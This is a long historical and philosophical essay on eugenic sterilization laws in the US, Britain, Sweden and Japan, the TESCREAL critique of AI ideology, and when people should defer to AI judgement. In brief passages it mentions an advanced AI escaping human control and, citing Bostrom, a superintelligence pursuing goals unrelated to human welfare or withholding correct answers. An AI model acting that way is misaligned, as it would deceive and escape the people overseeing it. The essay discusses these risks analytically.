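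Pennypacker seems to have had little respect for the people he protected. He later told a rowdy political audience that they owed him a vote of thanks for vetoing "the bill for the castration of idiots".

The veto did not prevent all sterilizations. Van Wagenen reported that by 1912, institutions in Pennsylvania and four other states without sterilization laws had operated on a considerable number of people, usually with the consent of parents or guardians. He had also heard that a Roman Catholic legislator had single-handedly defeated a sterilization bill in Pennsylvania, calling the operation an unjustifiable mutilation.

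Harry Sharp, the surgeon at the state reformatory in Jeffersonville, was a major influence on Indiana's law. He and the superintendent lobbied for it, according to the State of Indiana. Sharp had been sterilizing prisoners there since 1899 and said they had requested it. Van Wagenen counted 176 of these operations and about 125 compulsory ones in 1907 and 1908. Other estimates of Sharp's total range from 175 to 800, and historians disagree about how willing the early patients were.

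The compulsory operations stopped after Thomas Marshall became governor in January 1909. According to the University of Vermont, he threatened the funding of any institution that used the law. The Greenfield Reporter says he did so because he doubted the law was constitutional. He could object on that ground without disputing Sharp's beliefs about heredity, and the threat to funding worked faster than a lawsuit.

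Marshall's refusal was also easy to reverse. He left the law in force, so prisoners' protection depended on the next governor. A later governor, James Goodrich, noticed that nobody was following the law and pushed for the test case in which Indiana's highest court struck it down. The legislature passed a new sterilization law in 1927, with a right of appeal, and Indiana eventually sterilized about 2,500 people.

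### Signatures from relatives

California's hospitals usually asked for consent before sterilizing a patient, but mostly from relatives. F. W. Hatch, who ran the hospitals, described the procedure to Van Wagenen's committee in June 1912. A superintendent first wrote to or met the patient's parent or spouse and explained the operation, its results and its dangers. Once he had a signature, he sent the case to Hatch and the secretary of the State Board of Health for approval. If he could find no relatives and the patient was recovering, he might ask the patient.

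A mother could therefore stop the operation without giving any reason, let alone a scientific one. Most critics of eugenics never had that much power. But she was not the patient, and her interests might differ from the patient's, for instance because she might have to raise any grandchildren. She also heard about the benefits and risks from the official who had already decided in favour of the operation.

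The practice rested on an agreement between Hatch and the board's secretary, and they made exceptions. Hatch wrote that doctors had operated against the patient's wishes "in a few rare cases". Of the 220 people sterilized since November 1910, 34 were 19 or younger. Hatch reported that relatives were agreeing more readily than at first, which he attributed to public education. California went on to sterilize about 20,000 people, roughly a third of all those sterilized under eugenics laws in the United States.

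### Britain locked people up instead

British governments never legalized eugenic sterilization, but they did detain people. In 1912 the Liberal government proposed a Mental Deficiency Bill that would let local authorities place people in institutions and, in practice, keep them there for life. Josiah Wedgwood, himself a Liberal, led the opposition. In a speech that summer, recorded in Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates, he attacked deference as much as the bill.

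Wedgwood wanted a constraint on coercion that did not depend on the genetics. He did not claim to know more than the doctors, but he objected that an ordinary person had no way to argue with them about who was defective, and he wanted the House to resist "the growing authority of specialists". He conceded that breeding a healthier people might benefit society, but argued that Members of Parliament were "trustees for the freedom and rights of British citizens" and had to protect those rights however good the purpose.

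He also read the clauses closely. The bill covered people unable to compete "on equal terms with their normal fellows", which he thought might describe nearly half the country. A magistrate could send away someone who had only been charged with an offence. Another clause covered anyone whom the community had an interest in preventing from having children, and he called it about the most abominable thing ever suggested.

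Only 19 members had voted against the bill at its main debate in 1912. But a year later the Home Secretary, Reginald McKenna, brought back a revised version and credited Wedgwood and another Liberal, Handel Booth, with some of the changes. According to Hansard (1913), McKenna gave up the power to add new classes of people by ministerial order and left out anything that might look like "the Eugenic idea". He kept a clause that applied to feeble-minded women who had an illegitimate child while on poor relief, but not to the fathers.

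Booth still called the bill pagan and anti-Christian, and denied that feeble-minded parents necessarily had feeble-minded children. It became law that year. Surgery had been ruled out, but McKenna still expected the law to cover 20,000 to 30,000 people at first, and at least three times as many in the end.

### The bill of 1931 and the Brock committee

On 21 July 1931 Archibald Church, a Labour member, asked the House of Commons for leave to introduce the Eugenics Society's bill for voluntary sterilization. According to Hansard, he said the bill required consent from the patient and from a spouse, parent or guardian. It also required approval from the Board of Control, which supervised the care of mental patients, and then from a judicial authority such as a bench of magistrates.

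As written, the four consents gave much better protection than Carrie Buck had. But Church added that he personally saw the bill as "merely a first step", an experiment whose results would help prepare a bill for compulsory sterilization. Members who might have accepted the four consents now had good reason to think this protection would be temporary.

Hyacinth Morgan, a doctor and also a Labour member, replied with partly scientific arguments. He thought the apparent rise in mental deficiency came from better diagnosis, and he blamed poverty, bad nutrition and bad midwifery for much of the rest. He also made a nonsensical calculation of the odds against inheriting a defect from hundreds of billions of ancestral germ cells.

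His other arguments did not depend on the science. He said nobody could ask a child of ten to agree to lifelong sterility, and that a relative's consent raised the question of whether anyone may maim another person. Once Parliament allowed mutilation for the good of others, he saw "no brake" on what might follow. He called the bill class legislation and remarked that no expert had ever proposed sterilizing the royal families that passed on haemophilia. But Morgan still supported restricting disabled people's freedom. He warned that sterilized patients would be a menace to women and children, and wanted to segregate them.

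The House refused leave to introduce the bill by 167 votes to 89. Labour members voted against it by 130 to 31 (Redvaldsen 2012, *Eugenics as a Science and as a Social Movement*). Without Labour's votes, the bill would have passed this first stage by 58 to 37.

The existing law was also an obstacle. The Spectator's *The Sterilization Bill* reported that week that sterilization for anything but medical treatment was illegal, even when the patient asked for it. In practice this was less clear, and some surgeons would operate privately for a fee. The refusal therefore hurt people who wanted the operation but could not pay for it. Aylward and McGuire quote a woman who had lived apart from her husband for eight years because of mental illness in her family and hoped sterilization would let them live together again. The Eugenics Society turned her down because she had no disability herself, but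 its council members paid for an operation for a man with a hereditary deformity of the hands and feet. The society's general secretary then drafted a letter for him to sign and send to the newspapers, arguing that the poor should have what the rich could already buy.

The government appointed a committee under Laurence Brock in 1932, which heard 60 witnesses over 36 meetings, according to *Developing Eugenic Consciousness* (Barad, 2016). The committee dismissed Goddard's family studies as unscientific and left the genetics of mental deficiency uncertain. In 1934 it nevertheless unanimously recommended voluntary sterilization, partly because it thought many people classed as mentally deficient could not cope with being parents. Critics had largely won the argument about heredity, but supporters of sterilization relied on the argument about parenting instead. Utah's legislators changed arguments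 in the same way in 1961.

That February, Members of Parliament debated a motion asking the government to act on the report (Hansard, 1934). One of them, Wing-Commander James, said there was "clear evidence" that the public wanted a permissive law. The journal Mental Welfare predicted that most Anglican and Free Church leaders would not object if the bill had adequate safeguards. Ministers waited for stronger public demand, and the proposal died in the late 1930s.

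### Consent in Sweden

Sweden's parliament passed its first sterilization law in 1934 with the votes of the governing Social Democrats. Doctors could operate without consent only on people they judged legally incapable of giving it. A second law in 1941 put more weight on consent but also widened the grounds for sterilization to include an "asocial" way of life.

Officials could make it very hard to refuse consent. A patient might have to sign to leave an institution, to get permission to marry despite a condition such as epilepsy, to have an abortion, or to keep certain benefits. Maria Nordin signed in 1943 because, by her own account, it was the only way out of the institution where she lived. She said her teachers had thought her backward because she could not see the blackboard and had no glasses.

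Only the patient could refuse, and she needed no scientific argument to do so, but she did need somewhere to live if she refused. A consent form records that someone chose the operation, but not what the alternative was. Church's bill would have had the same weakness in Britain. Many of the patients it covered were in institutions, and a magistrate reviewing the three earlier consents would not necessarily have learned what a superintendent had said to get the patient to agree.

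According to *Not Fit to Breed*, most Swedes had never heard of the forced sterilizations until Maciej Zaremba wrote about them in the newspaper Dagens Nyheter in August 1997. His figure of 63,000 sterilized Swedes, which was reported around the world, includes women who wanted the operation. Wennerberg's *Sterilization and Propaganda* reports that more than 90% of the 63,000 were women. A government inquiry later estimated that about 21,000 people had been sterilized by force and another 6,000 pressured into agreeing. Together they made up roughly one person in 260 in a country of seven million, about ten times the American rate under state eugenics laws. Sweden began paying victims 175,000 kronor each in 1999.

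nordics.info's *Eugenics in the Nordic countries* describes the region's laws as ways to save money for strained welfare programmes, and finds little ethical debate about them before 1945. Welfare states had a practical interest in who would need support, and they ran the institutions and paid the benefits that gave officials their leverage. Still, Swedes argued in 1997 about whether the welfare state had caused the sterilizations or had eventually made them unnecessary, and both may be partly true.

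### Japan's law and the ruling of 2024

Japan had a sterilization law during the Second World War, but surgeons performed only about 500 operations under it. The much larger programme came after the war, under a democratic constitution. In 1948 parliament unanimously passed the Eugenic Protection Law, whose stated purposes included preventing the birth of "inferior" descendants. A doctor could apply to a prefectural committee to sterilize a patient who had not consented. In 1953 the health ministry advised that doctors could use restraint, anaesthetic or deception if necessary.

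Surgeons in Japan sterilized about 25,000 people, some 16,500 of them without consent. The youngest were nine years old. Patients could contest a committee's decision to sterilize them, but some didn't know about it and believed they were having their appendix out. Parliament removed the law's eugenic provisions in 1996 without compensating anyone. It offered victims 3.2 million yen each in 2019, after a woman sterilized at 15 sued the state.

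On 3 July 2024 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the provisions had been unconstitutional from the start, and refused to let the government rely on the 20-year limit for bringing claims. The judges held that the law's purpose could not justify such a sacrifice even under the social conditions of the time, so they did not need to settle any question of heredity. They applied this to patients who had agreed as well, reasoning that asking people to consent to surgery for that purpose already violated their dignity. Parliament raised the payment to 15 million yen that October, 28 years after the law ended, when many victims had died.

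### Were Catholics, Labour, the law or luck responsible?

Historians explain Britain's refusal of coercion in several ways. According to Barad, many now treat Labour's opposition as a major cause. Redvaldsen tests this explanation by comparing Britain with Scandinavia, which had similar science, elected parliaments and strong labour parties.

| Country | Main religion | Eugenics society | Labour or Social Democratic vote | Sterilization law |
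|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Protestant | yes | 31 for, 130 against | none |
| Denmark | Protestant | none with a popular membership | overwhelmingly for | 1929 |
| Norway | Protestant | none with a popular membership | none against | 1934 |
| Sweden | Protestant | yes | for | 1934 |

The labour vote matches the outcome in all four countries, but it doesn't explain why British Labour voted differently. Redvaldsen suggests that the Eugenics Society was itself to blame. Its journal had published many articles claiming that working-class people were inferior, and by 1931 Labour members may have distrusted anything it proposed. In Denmark and Norway, eugenics belonged to small circles of scientists and officials who had not insulted the voters. Sweden doesn't fit this explanation well because it had a eugenics society too. Redvaldsen answers that the Swedish Social Democrats had less choice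 because the bill came from their own government, which is plausible but adds a second cause.

Redvaldsen puts more weight on sexual crime. In 1923 more than 100,000 people petitioned the Danish parliament for action against sexual offenders. The next year the justice minister, Karl Kristian Steincke, a Social Democrat and a eugenicist, appointed a commission to consider castrating some offenders and sterilizing people with mental disabilities. The law of 1929 covered both, so people who wanted protection from rapists got a law that also applied to patients who had never hurt anyone. His evidence includes a newspaper editorial and a diplomatic report, which are good sources on how people discussed the law but weaker on why members of parliament voted for it.

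Labour also cannot explain why Britain passed no sterilization bill after 1931. The party fell to 52 seats in that October's election, and Conservatives dominated the new Parliament. Hart and Carr (2023), in *Sterilization and the British Conservative party*, blame the Eugenics Society's poor strategy. They argue that the Society was so anxious not to offend Labour that it failed to connect sterilization with Conservative concerns, including the economic depression. Germany's compulsory sterilization law, which took effect the same month the Brock report came out, may also have made sterilization less attractive.

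Catholics organized against eugenics. In *The Catholic fight against Eugenics in Britain*, Sutherland (2024), the grandson of one of the campaigners, argues that the Church was opposing a broad eugenic programme, not only contraception. But Catholics did not always agree. Van Wagenen describes a dispute in an American church journal in 1910 and 1911 in which two of the five main writers defended vasectomy. Pope Pius XI settled the matter at the end of 1930 by condemning eugenic sterilization. The Catholic argument was that the state may not mutilate an innocent person, which would hold even if all the eugenicists' pedigrees were accurate.

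Religion fits the wider pattern fairly well, since Scandinavia had hardly any Catholics and the mainly Catholic countries of Europe generally did not pass such laws. In Britain, its influence is hard to separate from that of Labour politics, because many working-class Catholics voted Labour. Some supporters of Church's bill complained that members had voted against it because they feared religious voters. Neither explanation fits Pennypacker or Marshall, who were Protestants and not labour politicians.

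Legal tradition explains less of the difference, because Britain and the American states shared the common law, which strongly protected people against unwanted surgery, yet more than 30 states passed sterilization laws. British surgeons' fear of prosecution may have mattered more. It made not operating the safe choice, and Parliament would have had to act to change that. Aylward and colleagues show that British geneticists were divided, but American geneticists were too.

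Chance probably played a larger part than a list of causes suggests. Small groups of enthusiasts had pushed through most of the early American laws, so one determined governor or legislator could decide whether a state adopted one. Four countries are also far too few to identify a cause. Suppose a historian considers ten yes-or-no traits that have nothing to do with sterilization, and each country has a fifty-fifty chance of having each one. Each trait has a one in eight chance of separating Britain from the other three, so the chance that at least one of the ten does is 1 − (7/8)¹⁰, or about 74%. Redvaldsen's comparison is better than this because he gives reasons and documents for the traits he picks, but the table alone would fit the four countries just as well if it left out the real cause.

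## What lesson does the record support?

Almost everyone who writes about eugenics now condemns it, but for different reasons. In *Looking into the shadow*, Cavaliere (2018) reviews how people bring up eugenics in debates about reproductive technologies, such as testing embryos for genetic disease. Writers who fault eugenics mainly for coercion tend to approve of such tests, since parents choose them, while those who fault it mainly for contempt for disabled people tend to object because they see the same contempt in the tests. Cavaliere complains that both camps often rely on a thin history, mostly of Nazi Germany.

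There are at least five explanations of what went wrong: the science was false, the state used force, governments put aggregate outcomes ahead of individuals, experts answered to nobody, or the public and its legislators wanted these policies. Some explain why the policies were wrong and others identify who caused them, so more than one can be true.

### Would better science have prevented it?

Carrie Buck's case is the best evidence that bad science was to blame, because an honest expert might well have saved her even without questioning the law.

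This explanation is weakest for Germans with Huntington's disease. Doctors were right about the risk to these patients' children, and a court could still order the patients sterilized. Better science can also expose more people to coercion, as when Punnett's calculation led him to propose restricting carriers too.

In *Defending eugenics*, the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly (2018) calls the evidence in *Buck v. Bell* flimsy but the decision's moral foundations defensible. On his charitable reading, the state may sterilize people who cannot make competent choices if the surgery involves little pain or danger and either benefits them or prevents the birth of children likely to do significant harm to future people. Objecting only to Virginia's facts does not answer this argument. A better objection is that the rule relies on officials to judge who is competent and whose children are likely to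 do harm, and Priddy got both wrong about Buck.

### Was force the wrong?

The sterilization campaign during India's Emergency is the clearest case against force. It was not based on a theory of heredity, and a policeman who took a man from a railway station to be sterilized wronged him whether or not India had too many people.

Japan is the hardest case for this view, since its Supreme Court held that the state had wronged even patients who agreed to sterilization. *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction* names two evils in past eugenics: imposing policies on people, and implying that the lives of less healthy people are worth less. A government could do the second without coercing anyone, for example by publishing a leaflet.

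A broader definition of "coercion" could reasonably cover Maria Nordin, who signed her consent to sterilization because she had no other way out of a Swedish institution. Payment is harder to classify. In Scott Alexander's 2023 dialogue in Astral Codex Ten, one character objects to paying people to be sterilized because poverty can push them into choices they cannot undo, which is the same reason governments ban the sale of organs. But if coercion included every tempting offer to a poor person, it would also include a lot of ordinary employment.

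### Was the mistake to add people up?

*Rare disease genomics and justice*, a report on a 2025 workshop, blames past abuses in genetics on putting individuals and families below "supposedly grander considerations" such as public health or progress. T4's record of the money saved by its killings fits this explanation best. But the explanation fails for T4's Jewish patients. Staff killed even those who could work, which made no sense by the programme's own economic reasoning and is better explained by hatred.

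Governments cannot simply ignore the combined effects of private decisions about children either. In *The problem with reproductive freedom*, Cavaliere (2019) points out that these decisions together change pensions and labour markets, which affects everyone. During the Zika epidemic that began in 2015, couples who conceived ran a higher risk of having a child with a disability, and together their decisions changed the population that public services had to support. She reports that Allen Buchanan and his co-authors, in their "autopsy" of eugenics, concluded that its fault was injustice, because the people who bore its burdens were not the people who were supposed to benefit. They rejected the view that its collective aim was the fault.

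That describes American sterilization well, but it fits China's birth limits less well, since they were not strictest for the poor or for minorities. Sharing the burden more equally would not have made it acceptable to force an abortion on anyone. A government may reasonably want a better overall outcome, so long as there are limits on what it can do to a person to get it.

### Unaccountable experts or willing voters?

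The complaint about unaccountable experts best fits Priddy's operations before the 1924 law, because he needed only a friendly board's approval. Oregon's governor, George Chamberlain, foresaw this kind of abuse. He vetoed a sterilization bill in 1909 because superintendents could too easily use it on mentally sound people, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Oregon State Board of Eugenics*.

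The complaint applies least to *Buck v. Bell*, where a board and three courts reviewed Priddy's decision, though it is fair to say they hardly checked it. But even a better review can help a bad law pass. In 1917 Oregon's legislature added a review board to its bill, which then became law. A court struck that law down in 1921, but the legislature passed an amended version in 1923 that lasted until 1983. Buchanan's paper proposes improving how institutions vet expert beliefs. In the online discussion of the paper, Kershnar objected that nobody had shown the vetters would make fewer mistakes.

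Perhaps experts mattered less than voters in bringing about sterilization laws. Denmark, with its mass petition against sexual offenders, supports this best, and Oregon supports it least. Freeman, in *Oregon Anti-Sterilization League*, describes how Bethenia Owens-Adair, a physician and campaigner for women's suffrage, promoted sterilization to legislators from 1905 until they passed a law in February 1913. Nine opponents in Portland formed a league and collected enough signatures to force a referendum. That November, voters rejected the law by 53,319 to 41,767.

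Some Oregon voters might have accepted a narrower sterilization law, since the University of Vermont reports that the league also attacked this one as too broad. But voters had clearly not demanded this law. Larson argues that where legislators did want sterilization, they took their cue from scientists and doctors. If so, the experts had partly created the political will.

These cases support the objection to force most strongly, because it applies to a correctly diagnosed Huntington's patient as well as to Buck, who was misdiagnosed. False science and prejudice mostly explain whom officials chose to harm. Accountability had more effect on how long officials could continue, as the Indian election showed.

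### An argument that proves too much

By 1917 the league's most vocal member, an alternative healer named Lora Little, had moved on to fighting compulsory vaccination. Her argument against sterilization, that the state was taking vast powers over people's bodies based on faulty reasoning, could be used against compulsory vaccination with little change.

Scientists were confident about eugenics, the government acted, and people suffered. But as a general argument for rejecting scientific advice, this history proves too much, because the same reasoning would also condemn the smallpox vaccine, which is clearly acceptable.

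Alexander's dialogue is mostly about this problem. One character, Beroe, defends voluntary eugenics, such as free contraception and sperm banks for talented donors. Adraste replies that Galton also wanted voluntary measures, and that his followers went on to coercion, so the whole subject should stay taboo. She expects that she would oppose any other idea with such a record.

Alexander then describes Ehrlich and the Indian sterilizations. Beroe argues that if hundreds of thousands of forced operations discredit eugenics, then millions should discredit environmentalism ten times as much. Adraste finds it easy to separate forced surgery from saving whales, and Beroe finds it just as easy to separate it from sperm banks.

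The comparison is unfair to environmentalists, since India had its own reasons for the campaign and Ehrlich's influence on it was limited. Eugenics is also closer to forced sterilization than whale protection is, because its whole purpose is to influence who has children. But Beroe gives a good example in Dor Yeshorim, a group that tests for mutations common among Ashkenazi Jews so that two carriers of the same deadly condition do not marry. Its aim is much the same as that of negative eugenics, but it involves neither surgery nor the state.

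By the end, Beroe accepts that past atrocities should make people wary of similar actions, but says those atrocities should rarely be a reason to limit speech or belief, because a society that bans ideas loses "the capacity for self-correction". Alexander endorses this in his own voice. The history mostly supports him. Thomas Hunt Morgan's criticism did little good while it stayed in private letters, and the censored press could not report what the police were doing during the Emergency. But open debate was not enough on its own, since states kept passing sterilization laws during decades when Americans could argue freely about eugenics.

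In a footnote, a third character, Coria, argues that governments may sometimes sterilize people, since they already seize property and impose quarantines, which would be crimes if private people did them. On this view Ehrlich was "stupid but not evil", and the way to do better is to be smarter. Alexander disagrees with Coria's conclusion but struggles to find a position between it and a state that does almost nothing. The differences between vaccination and sterilization suggest that such a position exists, even if nobody has a formula for it.

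### The cost of refusing sound advice

In 1999 South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, announced that the government would not provide AZT, a drug that treats HIV and helps prevent mothers from passing it to their babies. He called it toxic and later questioned whether HIV causes AIDS. *A socio-political history of South Africa’s National Health Insurance* reports that he had been influenced by a newspaper article that a magistrate with no medical training had written. According to the Harvard School of Public Health, he also described the drugs as a Western effort to weaken his country.

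*Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa* (Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues, 2008) estimates the harm this did between 2000 and 2005. For each year, it multiplies the number of AIDS deaths by the gap between the share of patients who got the drugs and the share who feasibly could have. In 2005, by its estimate, the country treated 23% of patients and could have treated 50%, so 320,000 × 0.27 = 86,400 people died who could have had treatment. The total for the six years is 334,300. The drugs do not cure HIV, but they would have extended these people's lives by an average of 6.7 years, or about 2.2 million years in total. A similar calculation estimates that 35,000 babies were born with HIV because their mothers did not get nevirapine, which the manufacturer had offered free.

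The estimated number of deaths depends heavily on how many patients South Africa could have reached. It falls to 226,800 if the country could have reached only 40% by 2005, and rises to 503,300 if it could have matched Namibia's 70%. Botswana reached 85%. Money was probably not the main obstacle, since the government also obstructed a $72 million grant to one province. AIDSTruth's *New study confirms that AIDS denialism caused more than 330 000 deaths* cites a separate estimate by Nattrass of 343,000 preventable deaths between 1999 and 2007, based on a comparison with the Western Cape, a province that defied the national policy.

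The figure of 334,300 may still be too high. Johnson, May and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the impact of antiretroviral treatment on adult mortality trends*, fitted a model to South Africa's death registrations and found that adult HIV deaths peaked at 231,000 a year, below the 320,000 that Chigwedere and colleagues used for 2005. With a lower death count, Chigwedere and colleagues' method gives 240,000 instead of 334,300.

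Mbeki's critics had much better evidence than the eugenicists did. Researchers had tested AZT in randomized trials, which compare patients who get a drug with similar patients who do not, and had published its side effects. Davenport had no comparable evidence. Following the scientists' advice also required no coercion, because many patients wanted the drugs that the government was withholding. A rule against compulsory treatment would not have helped these patients, who needed their government to believe the evidence.

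### Does AI ideology descend from eugenics?

Some critics of the AI industry trace its ideas to eugenics. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The movements' interests include enhancing human beings, creating superhuman intelligence and protecting the far future. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, argues that the values behind the race to build artificial general intelligence are rooted in Anglo-American eugenics.

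In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) writes that the old eugenicists wanted some groups of people to dominate others, whereas "digital eugenicists" want to replace biological humans altogether with uploaded minds or independent AI systems. As evidence that such people exist, Torres quotes the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, who says he meets many AI workers who think it would be good to "wipe out people".

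The historical link to eugenics is strongest for transhumanism. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* quotes the biologist Julian Huxley, who promoted the idea under that name in 1957 and was a prominent member of Britain's Eugenics Society. The claim is much weaker for the TESCREAL bundle as a whole. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, objects that Torres treats people who hold one of these beliefs as if they held them all. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research because he expects it to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths. Brennan grants that the two share assumptions outsiders may miss, including that intelligences descended from humanity should spread to other stars.

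The phrase "digital eugenics" also uses "eugenics" loosely, since replacing people with software is not a way of choosing who has children. It resembles eugenics in ranking beings by ability and accepting that the lower-ranked should disappear. That attitude is a good reason to oppose the people Lanier describes, but it is a poor description of someone like Yudkowsky, who is trying to prevent human extinction.

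Even if a belief were proven to descend from eugenics, that would not show it to be false. Karl Pearson wrote in 1901 that "inferior races" must be "extirpated", as Pearce recounts, but statisticians still rightly use his methods. Whether an advanced AI system could escape human control depends on facts about AI, not on Huxley's membership of the Eugenics Society. Cavaliere discusses the similar mistake of condemning something merely because it can be associated with the Nazis, which the philosopher Leo Strauss called *reductio ad Hitlerum*.

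A genealogy is more useful for finding assumptions that people inherited and never defended. Goddard reduced a person's many abilities to a single mental age and drew conclusions from it about the person's worth. Someone who now ranks people and machines on one scale of intelligence should be able to justify the scale, and its history is a good reason to ask for that justification.

A genealogy can also suggest predictions to test. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) draw partly on Gebru and Torres's account. They predicted that AI safety research would leave out racial harm, and said in advance which results would count against that prediction. They then used language models to sort the abstracts of 69,290 conference papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race.

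Part of that result comes from how the papers were sorted. Each paper could go into only one category, and the definitions put discrimination under ethics, so a paper mainly about racial harm would rarely have counted as safety research. The study is decent evidence that the two fields work on different problems, but it doesn't show whether the division comes from eugenics or from something more ordinary, such as what funders pay for.

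## When should people defer to an AI's judgement?

If a system is right more often than the officials who use it, they will usually lose accuracy by overriding it. This is the main argument for deferring to AI, and it does not depend on whether a machine can be wise or conscious.

Keren's *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* sets out in detail Joseph Raz's argument about an investor deciding whether to sell some shares. The investor knows only that a financial expert makes the right decision more often than he does. If he treats her advice as one consideration among several and overrules her when his own reasons feel strong, he will make fewer mistakes than he would alone, but more than she would. To make as few as she does, he has to let her judgement replace his own.

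Suppose an official answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a system answers 90% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 34 questions in every 100. The system will be right on 27 of those and the official on 7. An official who always follows the system is right 90% of the time, but this falls to 80% if he keeps his own answer in half of the disagreements and can't tell which ones he has right.

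Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, uses this argument to defend complete deference in matters of belief. She allows the authority to be non-human, and gives satellite navigation as an example. Some philosophers doubt that anything without beliefs or intentions can be an authority. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that AI could be a source of authority without being an expert. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, proposes working out when to rely on AI systems by treating them as if they were human informants. A ministry probably does not need to settle this dispute, because the shares argument uses only error rates.

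In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a future system that greatly outperforms people in virtually every field. Its beliefs would be more likely than ours to be true on most topics, so he argues that people should defer to it "whenever feasible", a principle he calls epistemic deference. He extends this to values, since people who are confused about what is right could let the system do part of the work of choosing goals. But he warns that a superintelligence might pursue goals that have nothing to do with human welfare. Such a system could know the right answer without giving it to people, so the principle is safe only if the system both knows the answer and shares it.

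### Reasons to hold back

Keren agrees that people should often defer but thinks the shares argument fails for beliefs. The investor has to sell or keep his shares, whereas someone forming a belief can also suspend judgement. If the official in the example believes only the answers on which he and the system agree, he will be wrong on 3% of all questions instead of 10%, though he will have no opinion on a third of them. Zagzebski answers that an authority can also call a question inconclusive, and that how often to withhold belief depends on how much one minds being wrong. Suspending judgement is a good option for a historian but helps a ministry less, because postponing a decision usually means keeping the current policy.

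Keren also points out, in a footnote, that the shares argument assumes the two possible mistakes are about equally bad, which matters more for policy. For example, a doctor who is right 70% of the time might disagree when the system recommends an irreversible operation. If patients who need the operation are as common as those who don't, the system will be right in 27 of every 34 such disagreements. But if a needless operation is more than about four times as bad as a missed one (27/7 ≈ 3.9), the doctor should still not operate, even while believing the system is probably right.

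Being more reliable than the user is not enough to justify deference either. In another of Keren's examples, Al knows that his own answer to a question is very likely to be wrong, and that a student, Sue, is only slightly less likely to be wrong. Al is not justified in believing Sue. Similarly, an AI system might forecast births in 2080 better than any demographer and still be very likely to be wrong.

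Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that AI makes the familiar dangers of deference worse. Users may assume that a system with an excellent record has already taken account of whatever they know. A human expert who is out of her depth may hesitate or contradict herself, but a system may give no such warning. A doctor who drops her own reasoning for an unexplained output has no reasons left, and over the years she may lose the skill to check it. (This fits image classifiers better than language models, which can explain their answers at length, though the explanation may not describe what produced the answer.)

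Lange therefore wants people to weigh an AI's output together with their own evidence. He gives four grounds for withholding deference:

1. The question lies outside the field in which the system has proved reliable.
2. There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
3. A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

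In all other cases, Lange's user defers. This is closer to Zagzebski's view than it seems, and it is consistent with the arithmetic. Overruling the system helps the official only when he is more likely to be right than it is, and on average he is right in just one disagreement in five. Lange's fourth ground helps him find those cases. For example, a radiologist who knows that a shadow on a scan is a scar from last year's surgery has a good reason to overrule a system that received only the image. A bad feeling about the scan is a much weaker reason, unless her record shows that such feelings tend to be right.

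### Moral questions

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, argues that moral questions are different because it matters that people understand why an answer is right. By understanding she means a set of abilities, such as explaining the reasons in one's own words and reaching the right conclusion in a similar but not identical case. People can rarely acquire these abilities just by being told the answer. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him to has done the right thing, but in Hills's view his action has no moral worth. She accepts that some people should defer anyway, including children and adults whose judgement is badly biased.

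Others defend moral deference more strongly. Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, points out that people defer whenever they take moral advice. In one of her examples, a couple planning a wedding wonder whether it is fair to ask the richer parents to pay more, and they ask a friend because the couple would benefit from one of the answers. Enoch, in *Moral Deference*, argues that people have a duty to minimize their risk of doing wrong, and that this sometimes requires them to defer to a moral expert. Howell, in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, takes a middle position, arguing that deferring may almost always be the right choice when finding out for oneself would be burdensome, but that reaching the answer without deferring would still have been better.

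The defenders seem right about moral worth as far as public policy is concerned. A woman facing forced sterilization needs an official to stop it, whether or not he fully understands why he should. But the abilities Hills describes also matter because someone who knows only the verdict may not know where it stops applying. Oliver Wendell Holmes started from a reasonable ruling on compulsory vaccination and stretched it to cover Carrie Buck's sterilization. An official who has learned from a reliable system that quarantine is permissible could make the same kind of mistake in the next supposed emergency, unless he thinks to ask the system again.

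In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) want AI moral advisers to question users instead of giving them verdicts. They compare telling a friend that it is raining with pointing to the window. A friend who looks outside no longer has to trust anyone's word, and can learn something even from an unreliable source. But people can learn this way only what they are able to follow. A prejudiced official might consider every point the adviser raises and remain prejudiced.

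Deferring also requires finding someone who is better at ethics than oneself. *A plea for moral deference* rejects the claim that there are no moral experts. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that moral deference seems suspicious because it looks like deferring to someone no better placed to judge than oneself. If so, deferring to an AI system should seem less suspicious once the system has shown that it is better placed, though whether it can show this depends on the question.

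### Four judgements in one recommendation

In a hypothetical country of ten million people, women have 1.4 children on average, and the government asks an AI system how to raise the birth rate. According to the system's output, larger child benefits would add 3,000 births a year, free nurseries would add 5,000, and restricting contraception and abortion would add 9,000 at almost no cost to the budget. The system recommends the restrictions. This recommendation contains four separate judgements.

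| Judgement | In the example | What could show that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | The restrictions would add 9,000 births a year | Births counted afterwards, compared with similar countries |
| Choice of objective | The country should aim for more births | Argument, but no count |
| Weighing of persons | The gains outweigh the harm to women who do not want to be pregnant | Argument, and tests for inconsistency |
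| Permission to compel | The state may override those women's decisions | Legal and moral argument, but no count |

The reliability of an AI's forecasts can be measured in principle, but a short record gives only a rough estimate. If a system has been right in 9 cases out of 10, the usual 95% confidence interval for its true reliability runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. For 9,000 out of 10,000, the interval is 89.4% to 90.6%. Birth policies resemble the first case, because countries adopt few of them and each takes years to show results. Demographers' estimates of how many births China's policies prevented still differ by more than a hundred million. Testing on past policies is quicker, but the system may have learned the outcomes from its training data.

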